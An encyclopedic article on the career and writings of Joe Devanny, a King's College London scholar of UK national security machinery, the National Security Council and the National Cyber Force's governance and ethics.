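# Joe Devanny: career and writings on UK national security and cyber policy

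## Education, government service and academic posts

Joe Devanny is an academic at King's College London, where he is a senior lecturer in the Department of War Studies and specialises in national security, according to his staff page, *Joseph Devanny*. He studies how the UK government makes national security decisions and how states use cyber capabilities. He is also deputy director of the Centre for Defence Studies, a research and consultancy centre at King's run by Professor John Gearson. Before taking these posts, he worked for the UK government for about six years, and in 2022 he returned part-time on a research fellowship at the Foreign Office.

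His main publications are a 2014 report on the National Security Council, a 2021 report on the National Cyber Force, and studies of South African and British cyber strategy. The National Cyber Force runs the UK's offensive cyber operations, which use computer networks to disrupt, deny or damage an adversary's systems.

### The part of government he writes about

Most of Devanny's work concerns a few bodies near the top of the British state. One is the National Security Council (NSC), a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister that coordinates foreign, defence and security policy. According to the Institute for Government's *The National Security Council*, the NSC was one of the first bodies created by the coalition government that took office in May 2010. The same government created the post of National Security Adviser, the prime minister's senior adviser in these areas.

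The adviser leads the National Security Secretariat, a staff inside the Cabinet Office. That department supports the prime minister and the cabinet, and tries to keep the other departments working to one plan. These committees, posts and staff are together usually called the national security machinery. Devanny has contributed to the debate about their design. In Civil Service World, a magazine for officials, he asked whether the government was right to undo a 2010 reform by combining the adviser's job with that of cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant.

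Three other bodies do much of the work that the centre coordinates. The Ministry of Defence sets defence policy and runs the armed forces. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), still commonly called the Foreign Office, handles diplomacy and overseas aid. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the signals intelligence agency, intercepts and analyses communications, and its National Cyber Security Centre helps British organisations defend their networks. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence are the main partners in the National Cyber Force.

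### Education and government service

Devanny holds degrees in European Studies and Political Science and a PhD in political theory from the University of Cambridge. His writing on cyber operations covers institutions, strategy and ethics rather than how the operations work technically.

He worked for the UK government from 2007 to 2013, according to his biography at The Conversation. That period covers the last three years of the Labour government, the change of power in May 2010 and the first three years or so of the National Security Council. He gives no department, grade or role there or on his King's page, so it is unclear whether he saw the council's work directly, and his claims about how it works have to be judged on his research.

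A short spell in academic publishing followed.

### From Whitehall history to War Studies

Between 2014 and 2016, Devanny was a postdoctoral research associate on the Contemporary History of Whitehall project ("Whitehall" is shorthand for the central departments of government). The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body, funded the project. The Policy Institute at King's and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, ran it jointly, and Devanny worked at both.

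The project examined how the size, shape and scope of central government changed between 1979 and 2010, with the aim of making that history useful to current policymakers. Its first publication was the report on the NSC. The job was a fairly natural way into research for someone just out of government, since it called for a historian's interest in how offices and committees developed and an official's interest in whether they do any good. He has kept his connection with the Institute for Government, and his entry in King's College London's research database, *Joe Devanny*, lists him as an Associate of the Institute from 1 May 2016.

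He then became a research fellow at the International Centre for Security Analysis, also part of the Policy Institute, though his start date is known only approximately. Civil Service World gave the centre as his affiliation in July 2016, when Theresa May became prime minister, and still described him as a King's research fellow in January 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. His article that January compared the tensions between outgoing and incoming American administrations with those in Whitehall.

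He then became programme director for security at Ridgeway Information, a company that grew out of King's. Devex's *Ridgeway Information*, a directory entry, lists the company's fields as open-source intelligence (research from publicly available material), the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and security in several regions of the world. Ridgeway sells research, consultancy and training, and describes its clients on its website as leading British and international organisations. This is his only job since 2014 outside a university or think tank, though the firm's methods came from King's.

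He moved from Ridgeway to the Department of War Studies as a lecturer. Public biographies give the order of his moves but not the year of this one. His Foreign Office fellowship required applicants to have a long-term appointment at a British research institution, so he must have held such a post by the time applications closed on 26 January 2022. He was promoted to senior lecturer later. King's still called him a lecturer on 21 July 2023, as did an older biography at the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, which refers to the fellowship in the past tense. He was deputy director of the Centre for Defence Studies before the promotion, since his biography at The Conversation lists him as both deputy director and lecturer.

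Devanny's interests have moved towards cyber policy. The same biography lists national security strategy, the role of intelligence analysis in decision-making, how opposition parties prepare for government, and British policy in Africa, especially Zimbabwe, but not cyber policy. The King's research database adds cyber strategy, "particularly the use of offensive cyber operations", and his staff page now lists only national security strategy and cyber statecraft. Each list is weak evidence on its own, because people trim them to suit the website, but his teaching and funded research suggest the same shift.

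He teaches National Security Studies and Cyber Diplomacy. He previously taught Intelligence in Peace and War, a course on political violence and counterterrorism, and several courses on cyber security and cyber power, including one on privacy, ethics and human rights.

### The Foreign Office fellowship, 2022–23

In 2022 Devanny won an Innovation Fellowship from the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. The scheme places researchers in a government department for a year. The Academy and the Foreign Office invited applications on five subjects (British Academy, 2021), and Devanny's was "law, values and ethics in the international digital and telecommunications environment".

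States compete over digital technology partly by building it and partly by writing the technical standards that everyone else's equipment must meet. The Foreign Office wanted the fellow to analyse how competing states apply their own values and legal ideas to both activities, and what the geopolitical results might be. The fellow would also help to devise policy by identifying who was taking part in these debates and whom Britain might reach. The subject was part of the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 review of security, defence, development and foreign policy.

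The Academy and the department had planned to support two fellows across the five subjects. They chose three, and two of them, Devanny and Russell Buchan, had the digital brief (British Academy, *Three outstanding researchers awarded Innovation Fellowships to work with FCDO*, 2022). Buchan was then at the University of Sheffield, and he and Devanny later wrote together about South African cyber strategy. The British Academy's award list, *Innovation Fellowships Scheme*, lists Devanny's grant as £93,594.67. The Academy paid 80 per cent of the full cost of each fellowship, so the full cost of Devanny's was about £117,000, most of it for his time.

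Under the terms of the call, fellows spent three to four days a week with the department, had a line manager there and needed security clearance. The fellow with the digital brief would join the Research Analysts, the department's in-house experts, and work closely with its National Security Directorate. Typical tasks were writing papers and shorter notes, briefing senior officials and ministers, meeting people from other departments and running masterclasses. The public record does not show which of these tasks Devanny did or what he advised.

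The fellowship's conditions on publishing affect how to read his later work. Fellows accepted the Official Secrets Act and a duty of confidentiality that continued after the year ended. A Foreign Office contact reviewed all their publications for sensitivity before submission. The department could demand changes if a text contained secret, confidential or personal information, or if it "could affect the Government's relations with other countries", but not merely because it disliked an argument. The ground concerning relations with other countries is potentially quite wide for an academic who writes about foreign governments' cyber policies, although nothing in the terms indicates that the department ever applied it to his work.

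The scheme is still running and now extends to the National Security Secretariat, which is at the centre of the machinery that Devanny studies. His colleague Hillary Briffa holds an Innovation Fellowship there for 2026–27, according to King's College London's *Dr Hillary Briffa*.

### RISCS and the CyCRAFT project

From 2023 to 2025 Devanny was a Project Fellow of the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS). The institute studies people and procedures as well as technology, including, for instance, why staff ignore security rules. The National Cyber Security Centre funds the institute, which has been based at the University of Bristol since January 2023, according to RISCS's *About Us*.

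The fellowship appears to be tied to a particular grant. RISCS's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) lists Tim Stevens among the new Project Fellows. Stevens, a specialist in international security at King's, had just won funding for a study named "Cyber Statecraft in an Era of Systemic Competition" (CyCRAFT). Devanny was on his team, and the dates of Devanny's fellowship match the project's planned two years. The grant was worth over £850,000, according to King's College London's *King's academics will support UK efforts to become a democratic cyber power* (2023). It came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. King's led the work, with the University of Bath and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, as partners.

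Cyber statecraft is a state's use of all its means, including diplomacy, law, industry and covert operations, to pursue its interests in and through cyberspace. In RISCS's *Exploring the UK's Cyber Statecraft*, Carmen Chas and André Barrinha of Bath give five reasons for treating it as a separate kind of statecraft: offensive tools are easy to obtain, borders matter little, private companies own much of the infrastructure, advanced economies depend on cyberspace, and officials must make policy for it even when they do not understand the technology.

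The British government has said since 2021 that it wants to be a "responsible, democratic cyber power", a state that uses its cyber capabilities under law, oversight and democratic accountability. The CyCRAFT team set out to determine what that would take in practice. King's College London's *Cyber Statecraft in an Age of Systemic Competition* starts from the premise that an ambition to lead abroad needs clear objectives and that the basic concepts are still shaky. The team divided the work into three parts. Bath took the theory and looked for better ways to measure and compare national cyber power. According to RUSI's *Cyber Statecraft in an Era of Systemic Competition*, RUSI studied private companies, including when a firm's activities support a government's policy and when they conflict with it.

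Devanny led the strand at King's on the "middle ground", the many countries that belong wholly to neither side in a dispute over who should govern the internet. Britain and other liberal democracies defend the existing system, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups share the work with governments. China and Russia favour "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls the network within its own territory. Devanny's strand concentrated on Brazil, India and South Africa, since Britain would need to know what such countries want before it could win them over. When King's announced the grant, Devanny said the team would "break down siloes" between countries and between the different groups involved in cyber statecraft.

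Dstl, part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, both helped support this research. The ministry and GCHQ are also the two main partners in the National Cyber Force. The project started from the government's own ambition, and the University of Bath describes its aim as giving the UK the "conceptual tools and empirical knowledge" to become the cyber power it wants to be. The funding cannot have influenced the 2021 report on the force, which came out two years before the grant, but it is relevant to Devanny's later writing on British cyber strategy. In his contributor biographies for RUSI and Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, he states that he writes in a personal capacity.

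The team began with a workshop on UK cyber statecraft in February 2024 and planned discussions with officials and others in Brazil, India and South Africa for the same year. In 2025 it released short explanatory videos on each country and a recorded discussion of India as a "sleeping cyber superpower". The project ran for two and a half years and ended on 28 February 2026.

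## Research on the National Security Council

Devanny's first major publication after leaving government was *The National Security Council: national security at the centre of government*, which he wrote in 2014 with Josh Harris, a researcher at the Institute for Government. The council was then four years old, and David Cameron had chaired it throughout. Devanny and Harris compared it with the arrangements of earlier prime ministers and concluded that the main difference was Cameron's sustained interest in it. Devanny has built on that idea ever since.

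### The 2014 report

The report combines a history of security coordination with the views of people who had used the new council. Sir Iain Lobban, a former director of GCHQ, had publicly called the council "one of the best things this government has done". According to the Institute for Government, a former member told Devanny and Harris that its creation was "like the lights coming on". The praise came largely from officials, who had gained regular access to ministers in 2010. It is good evidence that they preferred the new system, but weaker evidence that it improved decisions.

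The history covers about a century and starts with the Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers, senior officials and military officers together in peacetime. *National security planning should be an important part of any party’s preparations* (Devanny and Harris, 2014), a London School of Economics blog article, dates the committee to 1902 and its stronger secretariat to 1904. The secretariat became the basis of the Cabinet Office, created in December 1916, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *10 years of the National Security Council* (2020). After the Second World War, several cabinet committees shared responsibility for security, and prime ministers added senior posts when they saw a need, such as an intelligence coordinator in 1968 and a more powerful one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair came to prefer small, informal groups of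 advisers, an approach critics called "sofa government" under Blair.

Cameron's council, which was meant to correct earlier practice, met weekly when Parliament was sitting and more often in a crisis. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the Chief of the Defence Staff sat alongside senior ministers, and each meeting usually covered two topics. The new National Security Adviser coordinated the agenda, but the prime minister had the final say. The Adviser also chaired a weekly meeting of permanent secretaries, the top officials in each department. Lower-level committees prepared the business and followed up decisions.

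Devanny and Harris argued that these parts worked because of a "halo effect". The committee's authority comes from the prime minister, who chairs it. A department that dislikes a committee can send junior people, withhold information or quietly ignore the result, but doing so is much riskier when the prime minister has chosen the topic and will be in the room.

For the same reason, the benefits could disappear, and the report said they depended on three things. The prime minister had to keep giving the council time. The Adviser had to be credible across Whitehall, so the report said some future Advisers should come from outside the Foreign Office, which had supplied the first two. The Secretariat also needed enough capacity to challenge departments. Devanny and Harris doubted that it had this capacity, and thought the next defence review would be a major test of its ability to challenge the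 Ministry of Defence.

They also conceded that better coordination had not improved foresight. The government did not appear to have anticipated the Arab Spring, the Ukraine crisis or the rise of Islamic State. They proposed that the council drive improvements in how the agencies collect and assess intelligence, and thought better coordination might achieve much of this without a large increase in analysts at the centre.

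Lord Richards, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, said there was "a big difference between talking about strategic issues and being strategic", and that the council had only done the former. Devanny and Harris answered that Cameron had designed the council mainly to take decisions and see them carried out, and that a future prime minister could put deeper questions on the agenda. That is a fair defence of the council's design, but it means the country's strategic thinking depends on a busy prime minister's interest in it.

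### Planning in opposition

If so much depends on the prime minister, a new one's experience matters. Devanny and Harris pointed out that, of the five prime ministers since 1979, only John Major had been Foreign Secretary, and he held the post for three months. Summits, foreign crises and security threats then take up far more of new leaders' time than they expected. Parties bring a few advisers into government, but most of their help comes from the civil service, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Devanny and Harris therefore wanted opposition parties to decide before an election how they would organise that help.

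Their example was the Conservatives under Cameron, who planned the council in opposition and set it up within days of taking office. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former head of the Joint Intelligence Committee, largely oversaw the planning. Civil Service Quarterly records that one official had dismissed "instant cross-Whitehall coordination in a crisis" as a dream.

The lesson has limits, partly because voters seldom choose a government for its committee structure, so a party gains few votes by planning one. Devanny and Harris accepted that prior experience does not guarantee success, citing the Suez crisis of 1956, a blunder by a prime minister who knew foreign affairs very well. They also warned against assuming one perfect structure exists, because each prime minister works differently. A plan made for one leader may not suit the next, and a leader who takes over between elections has little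 time to make a new one.

### The 2015 article and Theresa May's arrival

Devanny's main thesis in *Co-ordinating UK Foreign and Security Policy* (RUSI Journal, 2015) was that the council's success is closely linked to how much the prime minister invests in it. Nobody could test this properly at the time, because Cameron was the only prime minister who had used the council until Theresa May replaced him in July 2016.

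May had the unusual advantage of having sat on the council for six years as home secretary, and she was the only minister to have served on it continuously since 2010. In *Could Theresa May's appointment prompt a rethink*, Devanny (2016) did not expect an immediate blueprint from her, since she had come from a demanding department rather than from opposition, but he thought she should review the support around her. Oliver Letwin, the minister who had overseen much of the detailed follow-up for Cameron, had left the government, and the Secretariat had shrunk since 2010.

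Sir Mark Lyall Grant, then National Security Adviser, argued for a small Secretariat, which he described as "mainly a co-ordinating" body. He reasoned that departments should do the substantive work because they have the specialists and the budgets. Devanny thought this would suit a prime minister content to rely on her cabinet for new ideas, but that one who wanted to shape policy herself would need more staff in the Cabinet Office or Downing Street.

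Devanny suggested that Theresa May could appoint political advisers from outside the civil service to test the advice officials gave her. They could serve the whole council or only her, and he noted that the choice would affect whose priorities they pursued. Alternatively, she could revive something like the forum of independent experts that Gordon Brown had convened as prime minister.

### Turnover and the Sedwill case

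Mark Sedwill succeeded Lyall Grant in 2017 as the fourth Adviser in seven years, and Devanny asked in Civil Service World whether such "churn" made for effective government. The objection to frequent turnover follows from the 2014 report. An Adviser has few direct powers over departments and has to work through relationships, which each newcomer must rebuild. But replacing an Adviser can be justified, because one who lacks the prime minister's confidence has little to offer. When Liz Truss became prime minister in 2022, she replaced Sir Stephen Lovegrove within 24 hours with Sir Tim Barrow, whom she knew from the Foreign Office.

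A different problem arose in October 2018, when Sedwill became cabinet secretary and head of the home civil service while remaining National Security Adviser. In *Mark Sedwill’s three hats*, Devanny (2019) gave a fairly generous account of the case for combining the roles. Cabinet secretaries had advised on war and security for most of the twentieth century, and the separate post was less than ten years old. Sedwill had a stronger security background than many of his predecessors. He was also promoting a "fusion doctrine", under which departments would combine all their capabilities on a security problem, and the head of the civil service was well placed to make them do it. Sedwill said the main purpose of his combined role was to make a success of Brexit.

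The argument against the change was that Sedwill could now give national security only part of his week. He had previously worked on it full-time with two deputies, and he still had only two. Appointing more would have split the subject between them, whereas the 2010 reform had been intended to bring it together under one person. Devanny could not see why a full-time Adviser was no longer useful. He suggested an independent review, but observed that May and Sedwill seemed not to see the need for one.

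### Covid-19, Afghanistan and the Joint Committee

The favourable account in Civil Service Quarterly appeared in February 2020, while Sedwill still held all three posts. It presented the council, which still met weekly after ten years, as a model of how the centre of government can adapt, and gave its Advisers much of the credit. It left open whether the council had made the country safer. The article quotes an unnamed "Civil Service report" on the "halo effect" of prime ministerial commitment and repeats the remark about the lights coming on. Both match the 2014 report, which is probably the source, so the article is not fully independent of Devanny's work.

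Within weeks the pandemic put the system under strain. In September 2021, just after the Taliban had taken Kabul, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found that ministers had abandoned the council's structures during covid-19 and improvised new ones, which it considered a serious mistake. It also called the limited preparation for NATO's withdrawal from Afghanistan "a systemic failure".

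The committee also criticised the government's recent reorganisation. Under a new two-tier system, the prime minister, by then Boris Johnson, would chair only half the meetings. The committee calculated that he would spend about 65 per cent less time in the council than under the weekly routine, and that senior ministers would spend about 30 per cent less time in collective discussion. It called this "a retrograde step".

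One of the UK Parliament inquiry's conclusions closely matches Devanny's thesis that strong structures cannot fully compensate for a disengaged prime minister. The committee also agreed with him about Sedwill, regretting the three years without a dedicated National Security Adviser and saying the job must be full-time.

The evidence on cause and effect is weaker. The 65 per cent figure was a forecast for the new system, so it cannot explain what went wrong during the pandemic, and the committee admitted that its information on Afghanistan was fragmentary. The committee also found faults that a more attentive prime minister would not automatically fix. Departments proposed the topics for discussion, so an issue that no department wanted to raise might never reach ministers. Risk management across government was loose, and money often went to whoever won a battle of wills with the Treasury.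 The council seems to need the prime minister's attention to work well, but these findings suggest that it also needs a good deal more.

One possible response was to put the council into law and require it to meet. The committee saw advantages in this but did not recommend it, because a statutory body might be too rigid. Devanny has likewise argued that no single arrangement suits every prime minister. A new prime minister could easily change the council, as Truss soon did when she briefly turned it into a "Foreign Policy and Security Council", or scrapped it altogether, according to City AM's *As global crises grow, Sunak should embrace the National Security Council*.

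### The 2024 election essay

Devanny returned to the question during the 2024 general election campaign in *The next UK government should reform the national security process*, an essay for King's. He complained that neither main party had said how it would organise security decisions. He wanted the winner to review the process but keep its main parts. He argued that the council should stay small, with around eight to ten regular members, so that discussion could flow, and that it should both set strategy and press departments to deliver. He also wanted the prime minister to attend regularly, because departments would take frequent absences as a sign that they could probably ignore the council.

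His most specific proposal was that 20 per cent of the Secretariat's new recruits over five years should come from outside government, including universities, charities, think tanks and companies. He presented the figure as an achievable aim but gave no basis for it. The Joint Committee had pointed to the same weakness in 2021, when it recommended regular contact with outside experts and noted that earlier promises of this kind had not been kept.

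The essay also discussed General Gwyn Jenkins, whom Rishi Sunak had chosen in April 2024 as the next National Security Adviser. Devanny thought Sunak should have left the choice until after the election, but that Keir Starmer, if he won, should keep Jenkins at least for the transition. Jenkins never took up the post, although Devanny described him as already in it. The new government dropped the appointment, and in November Starmer chose Jonathan Powell, Blair's former chief of staff (Markson, 2024, *Starmer appoints Jonathan Powell as national security adviser*).

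Powell was the first Adviser to be a special adviser, a political appointee who is not allowed to manage civil servants or control budgets. Under the arrangements described in the Institute for Government's *National security adviser*, he would attend the council but could not be its secretary, and the heads of the intelligence agencies would report to the cabinet secretary. Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, wrote in *Starmer’s New National Security Adviser* that closeness to the prime minister could give Powell more influence, since most of the Adviser's power comes from seeming to speak for Downing Street. Savill also noted that it could separate Powell from the staff who do the work, and make the post change hands whenever political fortunes change. Devanny's thesis helps explain why Starmer might accept that trade-off, but is less helpful for judging whether the organisation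 supporting the Adviser would suffer.

### A defence review before a security strategy

Starmer began by reviewing defence alone rather than security policy as a whole. He ordered the "root-and-branch" defence review days after taking office in July 2024, according to Civil Service World's *PM orders strategic defence review*. He changed course in February 2025 and commissioned a national security strategy, as American officials distanced themselves from Europe and Ukraine. He announced it alongside a large transfer of money from overseas aid to defence. Both documents came out in June 2025, the defence review first. Rethinking Security (2025), a critic of the new strategy, pointed out that in every earlier round the security strategy had either preceded the defence review or formed part of the same exercise.

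Devanny (2020) had argued in *The year ahead* that a review directed from the centre should produce "one coherent view underpinning expenditure". By that standard, Starmer's government was working in the wrong order, because it was reviewing the armed forces before it had settled what it wanted them to do and what else it needed to pay for. Devanny had also told Labour in 2020, in *Secure outlook*, an essay for the Fabian Society, that it could rebuild its credibility by setting out its defence priorities while in opposition.

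*Keir Starmer's slow motion defence crisis* (LabourList, 2026) argues that a single review in 2024 would have forced Starmer to choose between priorities for his whole term. Instead, the government launched a string of smaller reviews, rushed the aid cut and let the defence spending plan drift. Two defence ministers, John Healey and Al Carns, resigned in June 2026 because the government still had no agreed plan to fund the defence review's proposals.

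Starmer had some reason to start with defence. He wanted to act quickly as threats grew, and he had inherited a broad strategy, the 2023 update of the Integrated Review, which a LabourList essay presumes he largely accepted. Even this process could have worked, according to the essay, if ministers had promptly turned the review's findings into decisions, so the order of the documents explains only part of the trouble. The government finally released its Defence Investment Plan around the start of July 2026, according to Chatham House's *Will the UK’s next prime minister finally have a ‘national conversation’* (2026).

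### The machinery in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and quickly reorganised the centre of government. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core Cabinet Office staff who serve the prime minister and cabinet. The announcement does not mention the National Security Secretariat. Rodgers's *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10* (2026) reports that Powell stayed on as Adviser, so this time the Adviser did not change with the prime minister.

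The council survives in a form similar to the one it had under Cameron. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2021), updated on 10 September 2026, shows Burnham as chair and seven other ministers as members, which is within the range Devanny recommended. The list does not show how often they meet. Burnham also chairs a sub-committee on nuclear matters, and Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, chairs one on resilience.

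The centre of government has gained some direct control over funding. Starmer (2026) told Parliament in April 2026 that management of the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work across government on major threats, had moved permanently from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office.

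## The 2021 report on the National Cyber Force

In his work on the National Security Council, Devanny asked how ministers can make several departments follow one plan. The National Cyber Force (NCF) poses the same problem within a single organisation. Its two main partners are GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, but it also draws on the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which runs agents abroad, and on Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. Boris Johnson announced the force on 19 November 2020, about seven months after it started work.

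In September 2013 Britain became the first country to publicly acknowledge having offensive cyber capabilities. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence then ran a joint National Offensive Cyber Programme, and in 2017 the defence secretary said that Britain was routinely using offensive cyber operations against Islamic State. In September 2018, six months after the Salisbury poisonings, the government pledged £250 million for a larger successor to the programme.

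Johnson left it unclear what the force was mainly for. He named terrorists, serious criminals and hostile states as its targets, and it would also support military operations. It was equally unclear who would control it. GCHQ had operated on computer networks for longer and supplied the first commander, but the ministry would provide more of the money. The foreign secretary authorises some operations and the defence secretary others. According to Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues' *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (2021), GCHQ and the ministry had already had a long dispute over who had authority for specific operations.

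### The ethics essay of December 2020

Defence sources had told reporters that British cyber operations could be used to turn off the lights in Moscow. Less than three weeks after Johnson's announcement, Devanny (2020) asked in *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber* whether a responsible government should want to do such a thing. He used the sociologist Max Weber's contrast between an ethic of conviction, under which people act on their beliefs, and an ethic of responsibility, under which they answer for the consequences. He argued that elected leaders are responsible for the consequences of both the operations they approve and those they reject.

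Devanny divided operations into three kinds, simplifying a five-level scale by Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre. "Skirmishing" disrupts the digital infrastructure that hostile states, terrorists or criminals use to harm the UK. "Cyber solo" operations threaten or attack an adversary's infrastructure outside wartime. Integrated operations support the armed forces in wartime. These could do the most damage, but Devanny thought they posed the fewest new ethical problems, because the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to spare civilians and avoid unnecessary suffering. He also found skirmishing fairly easy to justify, although less so when the adversary's equipment is in a third country whose government does not know about it.

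Cyber solo operations troubled Devanny most. Threatening to attack a power grid deters an adversary only if the adversary believes Britain would do it. An adversary who discovers preparations for an attack may also mistake them for the start of one. If every capable state prepared to target civilian infrastructure, that infrastructure would be less safe everywhere, including in Britain. He applied similar reasoning to smaller operations. Interfering with one bank account might serve a specific national purpose but weaken confidence in a financial system that everyone uses.

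The same conflict arises when officials discover a flaw in widely used software. They can keep it secret for espionage or offensive operations, or disclose it so the maker can fix it. Officials settle most cases through the government's "equities process", and only the hardest reach a secretary of state. Devanny pointed to WannaCry, the ransomware that hit the National Health Service after the US National Security Agency lost control of its hacking tools. He wanted a revived cyber sub-committee of the National Security Council to review these decisions regularly, and proposed that Britain keep only a "minimum effective" offensive capability.

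The essay is less convincing on deterrence. Devanny wrote that Britain should be able to deter Russia without threatening civilian infrastructure, but he did not explain how. He also conceded that deterrent operations might well become part of the NCF's mission if adversaries did not change their behaviour. In the report that followed, he and his co-authors placed much less weight on deterrence.

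### How the report came about

The report came out in April 2021, a month after the Integrated Review. Andrew Dwyer was a geographer at Durham University, and Amy Ertan was finishing a doctorate in information security at Royal Holloway. They co-directed the UK Offensive Cyber Working Group, an academic initiative. Tim Stevens headed the Cyber Security Research Group at King's. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, paid for the project through an account that the Policy Institute at King's administered, so the money did not come from the organisations under study. Martin, who had left government, wrote an admiring foreword.

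The four set out to evaluate the force's structure and role using public sources, including strategies, ministers' speeches, audit reports and press coverage. From these they could trace how the force had developed, what ministers had asked it to do and how Britain interpreted the relevant law, but they could not determine how the force divided its time or whether its operations worked. For example, ministers had talked mostly about operations against Islamic State, but Devanny and his colleagues could not tell whether counterterrorism took up most of the force's effort or whether operations against states were too sensitive to mention.

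At an event the next month, Ertan said she did not know what the balance of missions would be, according to the Henry Jackson Society's transcript, *UK Offensive Cyber & the National Cyber Force* (2021). The group wanted to start a debate about governance, strategy and doctrine, which people could discuss openly even if technical details had to stay secret. The report is therefore more useful as advice on running the force than as an assessment of its performance.

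### The argument

Devanny and colleagues held that a country's cyber power depends first on its cyber security. Most attacks on the UK exploit weaknesses in systems that businesses, public services and households use every day, and an offensive force does not fix those weaknesses. They therefore gave offensive capability "an important but subordinate place" in national strategy.

They also thought politicians might expect too much of it. Offensive operations can disrupt or damage particular adversaries, but they will not win a war on their own. They judged it nearly impossible to deter or coerce a state through cyber operations alone. Ministers had nevertheless spent years presenting these capabilities as a way to punish attackers.

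The report then considered the force's resources. Even if the force reached its planned size by 2030, it would have only about half the staff that US Cyber Command had in 2021. It could not do equally well against terrorists, criminals and hostile states while also preparing for war. It would also have to choose whom to recruit, since a few highly skilled operators can do different things from a larger, less experienced workforce. Hiring for the NCF might take people away from intelligence and cyber security.

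Somebody therefore had to set priorities, and Devanny and his co-authors wanted ministers to do it. Otherwise GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence would bargain over them, and the ministry might expect its larger budget contribution to give it more control. The authors accepted that officials from both organisations would write the briefings and shape the options, so ministers would need staff at the centre of government who could arbitrate. The existing arrangements did not reliably provide this. The National Security Council's cyber sub-committee appeared not to have met since Johnson became prime minister in July 2019, although the Integrated Review had just announced a small ministerial group on cyber.

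The law could not settle the priorities either, because a lawful operation might still harm civilians indirectly or weaken rules that Britain wanted other states to follow. The British government had explained in some detail when it could lawfully use offensive operations, but had said much less about when it should. The report asked the government to explain its ethical position publicly and to train all NCF staff in ethical reasoning.

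### The recommendations

The most specific proposal was to appoint a deputy National Security Adviser solely for cyber, which earlier deputies had handled along with other subjects. Devanny and Dwyer (2021) added in their summary for King's, *What does Britain's new Cyber Force mean for the future*, that the new deputy should run a central unit supporting the ministerial group. Devanny and colleagues wanted a senior minister to chair that group, perhaps the prime minister or the chancellor. They also suggested giving some junior ministers cyber responsibilities across two or more departments.

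The report recommended that the force mainly conduct persistent, low-level operations against the cyber infrastructure of hostile states and criminal groups, and support military operations. It favoured this over attacking adversaries' critical infrastructure, which it treated as more controversial. The recommendation excludes the most alarming option but leaves most of the force's remit in place. The report wanted ministers to face hard choices, but it gave them little help with the hardest, such as choosing between a ransomware gang, a Russian intelligence unit and preparations for a war.

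The government planned to put the force's headquarters in the north of England, while its parent organisations had theirs in the south. Devanny and his co-authors warned against a "Potemkin office" that impressed visiting ministers but held few staff, and expected that persuading specialists to move would cost money. They also wanted the Cabinet Office to audit the cyber workforce across defence, security and intelligence, and called for continuous assessment of the force's effectiveness, with oversight by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

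The report favoured close cooperation with the United States, NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also said Britain should keep the ability to act alone and be careful about copying American doctrine. US Cyber Command had adopted "persistent engagement", which means confronting adversaries constantly, often outside American networks. France and Germany took more restrictive positions, so following the US too closely could cause trouble with other allies.

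### A British "fudge"

A month later, Devanny and Stevens (2021) described the organisational problem more bluntly in *What Will Britain's New Cyber Force Actually Do?*, published by the American defence website War on the Rocks. They called the NCF a "fudge", an arrangement that more or less satisfies everyone but is nobody's first choice. They saw real advantages in combining different skills and legal powers in one organisation. But the force borrowed its people from largely independent agencies and did not set its own strategic priorities, and it could end up with only what each agency was willing to share.

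They also saw a danger in the equities process, in which people who wanted to use software flaws for spying argued with people who wanted them fixed. The NCF would add another group with an interest in secrecy, and the public would suffer if more flaws went unrepaired. Records of those discussions are not public, so this was a prediction, but it gave a concrete reason for a senior official to oversee all cyber policy.

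Devanny and Stevens again preferred operations against adversaries' own cyber infrastructure to attacks on civilian energy or transport. They argued that hospitals should be off limits to everyone, but accepted that ministers might consider some infrastructure targeting necessary as a last resort.

They also complained that the government would not name the force's commander. The National Cyber Security Centre had a well-known chief executive who could explain its work, but offensive operations had no equivalent spokesperson. As a result, the British public and other governments might struggle to understand what Britain thought acceptable.

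### What "responsible, democratic cyber power" requires

When asked about acceptable conduct, ministers usually answered that Britain was a "responsible, democratic cyber power". The Integrated Review defined cyber power very broadly, as the ability to protect and promote national interests in and through cyberspace. In *The Review and Responsible, Democratic Cyber Power*, Devanny (2021) tried to work out what "responsible" and "democratic" added.

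He began with conduct that Britain condemns in others. A responsible state does not shelter cybercriminals, commit cybercrime or attack critical civilian infrastructure to coerce another government. This test works well for flagrant cases but poorly for espionage, which democracies also practise. American politicians had demanded retaliation for SolarWinds, a breach of widely used software for which the US government blamed Russian intelligence. Devanny thought they had forgotten what Edward Snowden's leaks revealed about their own country's spying. Capabilities to attack infrastructure are similarly hard to classify when a government holds them in reserve in case deterrence fails.

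For Devanny, responsibility depends heavily on how a government makes decisions. The government needs knowledgeable people and clear ministerial ownership, and it has to let the public debate its choices. He compared the publicity about the NCF to a restaurant menu with too many dishes, which ministers had to reduce to a set menu. A well-informed cabinet committee could still approve a reckless operation, so his procedural test also needs the limits on targets that he proposed in 2020.

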